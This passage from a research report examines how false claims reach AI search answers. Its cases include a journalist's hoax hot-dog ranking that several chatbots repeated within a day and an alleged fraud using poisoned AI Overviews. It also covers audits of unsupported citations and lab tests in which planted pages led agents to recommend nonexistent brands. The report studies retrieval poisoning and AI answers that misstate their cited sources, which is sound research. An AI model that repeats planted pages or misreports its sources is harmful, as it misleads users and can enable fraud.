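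The second case involved a single web page. In February 2026, a BBC technology journalist published an article on his personal website ranking technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, citing a championship that does not exist. According to his account, quoted in *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026), the Gemini app, Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above its search results) and ChatGPT were all repeating the ranking within 24 hours. They sometimes noted that it might be a joke, and Anthropic's Claude was not fooled.

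Someone who checked the ranking with all three would have gotten three matching answers, two from the same company and all based on a single source. Asking several chatbots would have exposed the error only if one of them was Claude. The claim almost certainly reached the answers through search, since it appeared in them within a day, although Schneier's title refers to training data.

The answers may have improved once other people wrote about the hoax. A reader of Schneier's blog asked Grok about it later that month, and Grok explained that the article was deliberately fake. This is weak evidence, since Grok was not one of the chatbots in the original test. Published corrections do not always help. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about false claims circulating online, and several repeated the claims both before and after Full Fact published its fact checks.

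False claims also reach AI answers outside experiments. Full Fact's *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images* describes summaries that gave the wrong place or date for video clips, as social media posts had. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Dupré, 2026) describes the FBI's allegation that an Oregon man used false information in AI Overviews to pose as an American football player. He and a partner allegedly took $1.3 million from dozens of women.

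### When the page does not support the answer

A program that checks citations would have approved the hot-dog answers, because the journalist's page contained the claim. AI search can also fail by citing a page that does not contain the claim.

| | Claim is true | Claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Cited page states it | The citation works | The page is wrong, as with the hot-dog ranking |
| Cited page does not state it | The answer may be right, but the citation does not show it | The service has made a mistake of its own |

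Most audits of AI search compare the two rows. Truth discovery is meant to help with the top right-hand cell.

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, found that about one in nine claims in AI Overviews lacked support. They entered 55,393 trending searches into Google over 40 days, collected 7,583 Overviews and split these into separate claims. A language model then compared 98,020 claims with the text of the pages each Overview cited. Petrova (2026) reported the finding in November in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries aren’t backed…*.

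| Result | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Supported, sometimes only in broader terms | 89.0% |
| Not mentioned in any cited page | 7.0% |
| Contradicted by a cited page | 2.7% |
| Cited pages conflict | 1.4% |

The true share of unsupported claims is probably below 11%. Xu and colleagues did not collect pages from Facebook, YouTube and other social media sites. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the Overviews that cited them, the share would fall to 5.3%. Weather pages also changed after Google wrote a forecast and before the researchers saved the page, so correct forecasts looked unsupported. The model's verdicts seem dependable, since they matched human judgment on 98 of 100 claims.

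A second audit, by the AI company Oumi, appears to give a much worse result. It found that AI Overviews were accurate about nine times in ten, but that about half contained facts their cited sources did not support. According to the technology site The Decoder, the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% with Google's Gemini 2 model to 56% with Gemini 3. Google objected that the test questions came from a flawed benchmark, according to TechRepublic's *Google AI Overviews*.

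The two audits' results are more similar than they first appear, because Oumi counted whole answers and Xu and colleagues counted individual claims. An Overview contains about 13 claims on average, so even a low error rate per claim affects many Overviews. In Xu and colleagues' data, 58% of Overviews had at least one unsupported claim, which is close to Oumi's figures.

Neither audit's headline figures show how often a cited page was wrong. In the audit by Xu and colleagues, the hot-dog ranking would have counted as a supported claim. Misreporting a source and relying on a false one also need different remedies. Xu and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.045) between the quality of the cited sites and whether the claims had support, so choosing more reliable sources would probably not stop Google from misreporting them. Making answers match their citations would not fix errors in the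 cited pages.

The audit also suggests that truth discovery would often lack the conflicting claims it needs. The cited pages conflicted on only 1.4% of the claims, though a service might find more conflict among the pages it retrieves but does not cite.

Counting citations can also mislead, because two links in an answer may lead to copies of one article. Fortune (2025) reports that an earlier study found AI search engines citing syndicated and copied versions of news articles.

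### Comparing live services with the laboratory

The live services seem much more gullible than the model that Yu and colleagues tested, partly because the results are in different units. The model gave at most 0.5% of its citations to deliberately false pages, while the services cited planted articles about junior programmers in about 5% of responses. In the 120-question survey, the services had cited an average of 14 pages per response. At that rate, if each affected response cited one planted article, such articles received about 0.3% of all citations. The two results are therefore compatible on subjects with plenty of other pages.

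They differ most when nobody else has written about the claim. Here the better comparison is with the shopping agents that Bi and colleagues tested, which recommended nonexistent brands in 43% to 51% of runs after seeing a planted page. The corresponding figure in the Cornell simulation was 38% to 51%. On the live web, a false page must also get into the search results:

chance of a false answer = chance that the search finds the page × chance that the answer repeats it once found.

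For Co-STORM, the two factors were 61% and 51%, which multiply to 31%. Laboratory experiments often fix the first factor, retrieval, by supplying the false page. Field tests include retrieval but cannot measure it separately, because commercial services do not reveal everything they retrieve. If a planted article does not affect a service's answer, the service may have rejected the article or never found it. Field tests also go out of date as companies change their services.

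Single cases like the hot-dog ranking show that AI search can be fooled and how quickly it can happen, but not how often it does. Journalists have no story to publish when their fake pages fool nobody, so the known cases are mostly successes. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by also reporting failed attempts. For example, DeepSeek never cited their articles about the three original subjects or the ten later ones. But their rates cover only deliberately planted claims, most of them about things that nobody else had mentioned.

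Shared mistakes in ordinary AI-written pages, by contrast, usually concern real people and events, are unintentional, and may appear on many sites with unconnected owners. None of these field tests measured how often such mistakes reach AI answers. Xu and colleagues already have much of the material needed to study this, since they saved the claims together with the pages that support them. Researchers could check 1,000 of the supported claims against official records or original documents and trace each false one back to its first appearance. If 2% were false, they would have about 20 to trace, enough for a first look at whether such errors spread mainly by copying or arise separately on different sites.
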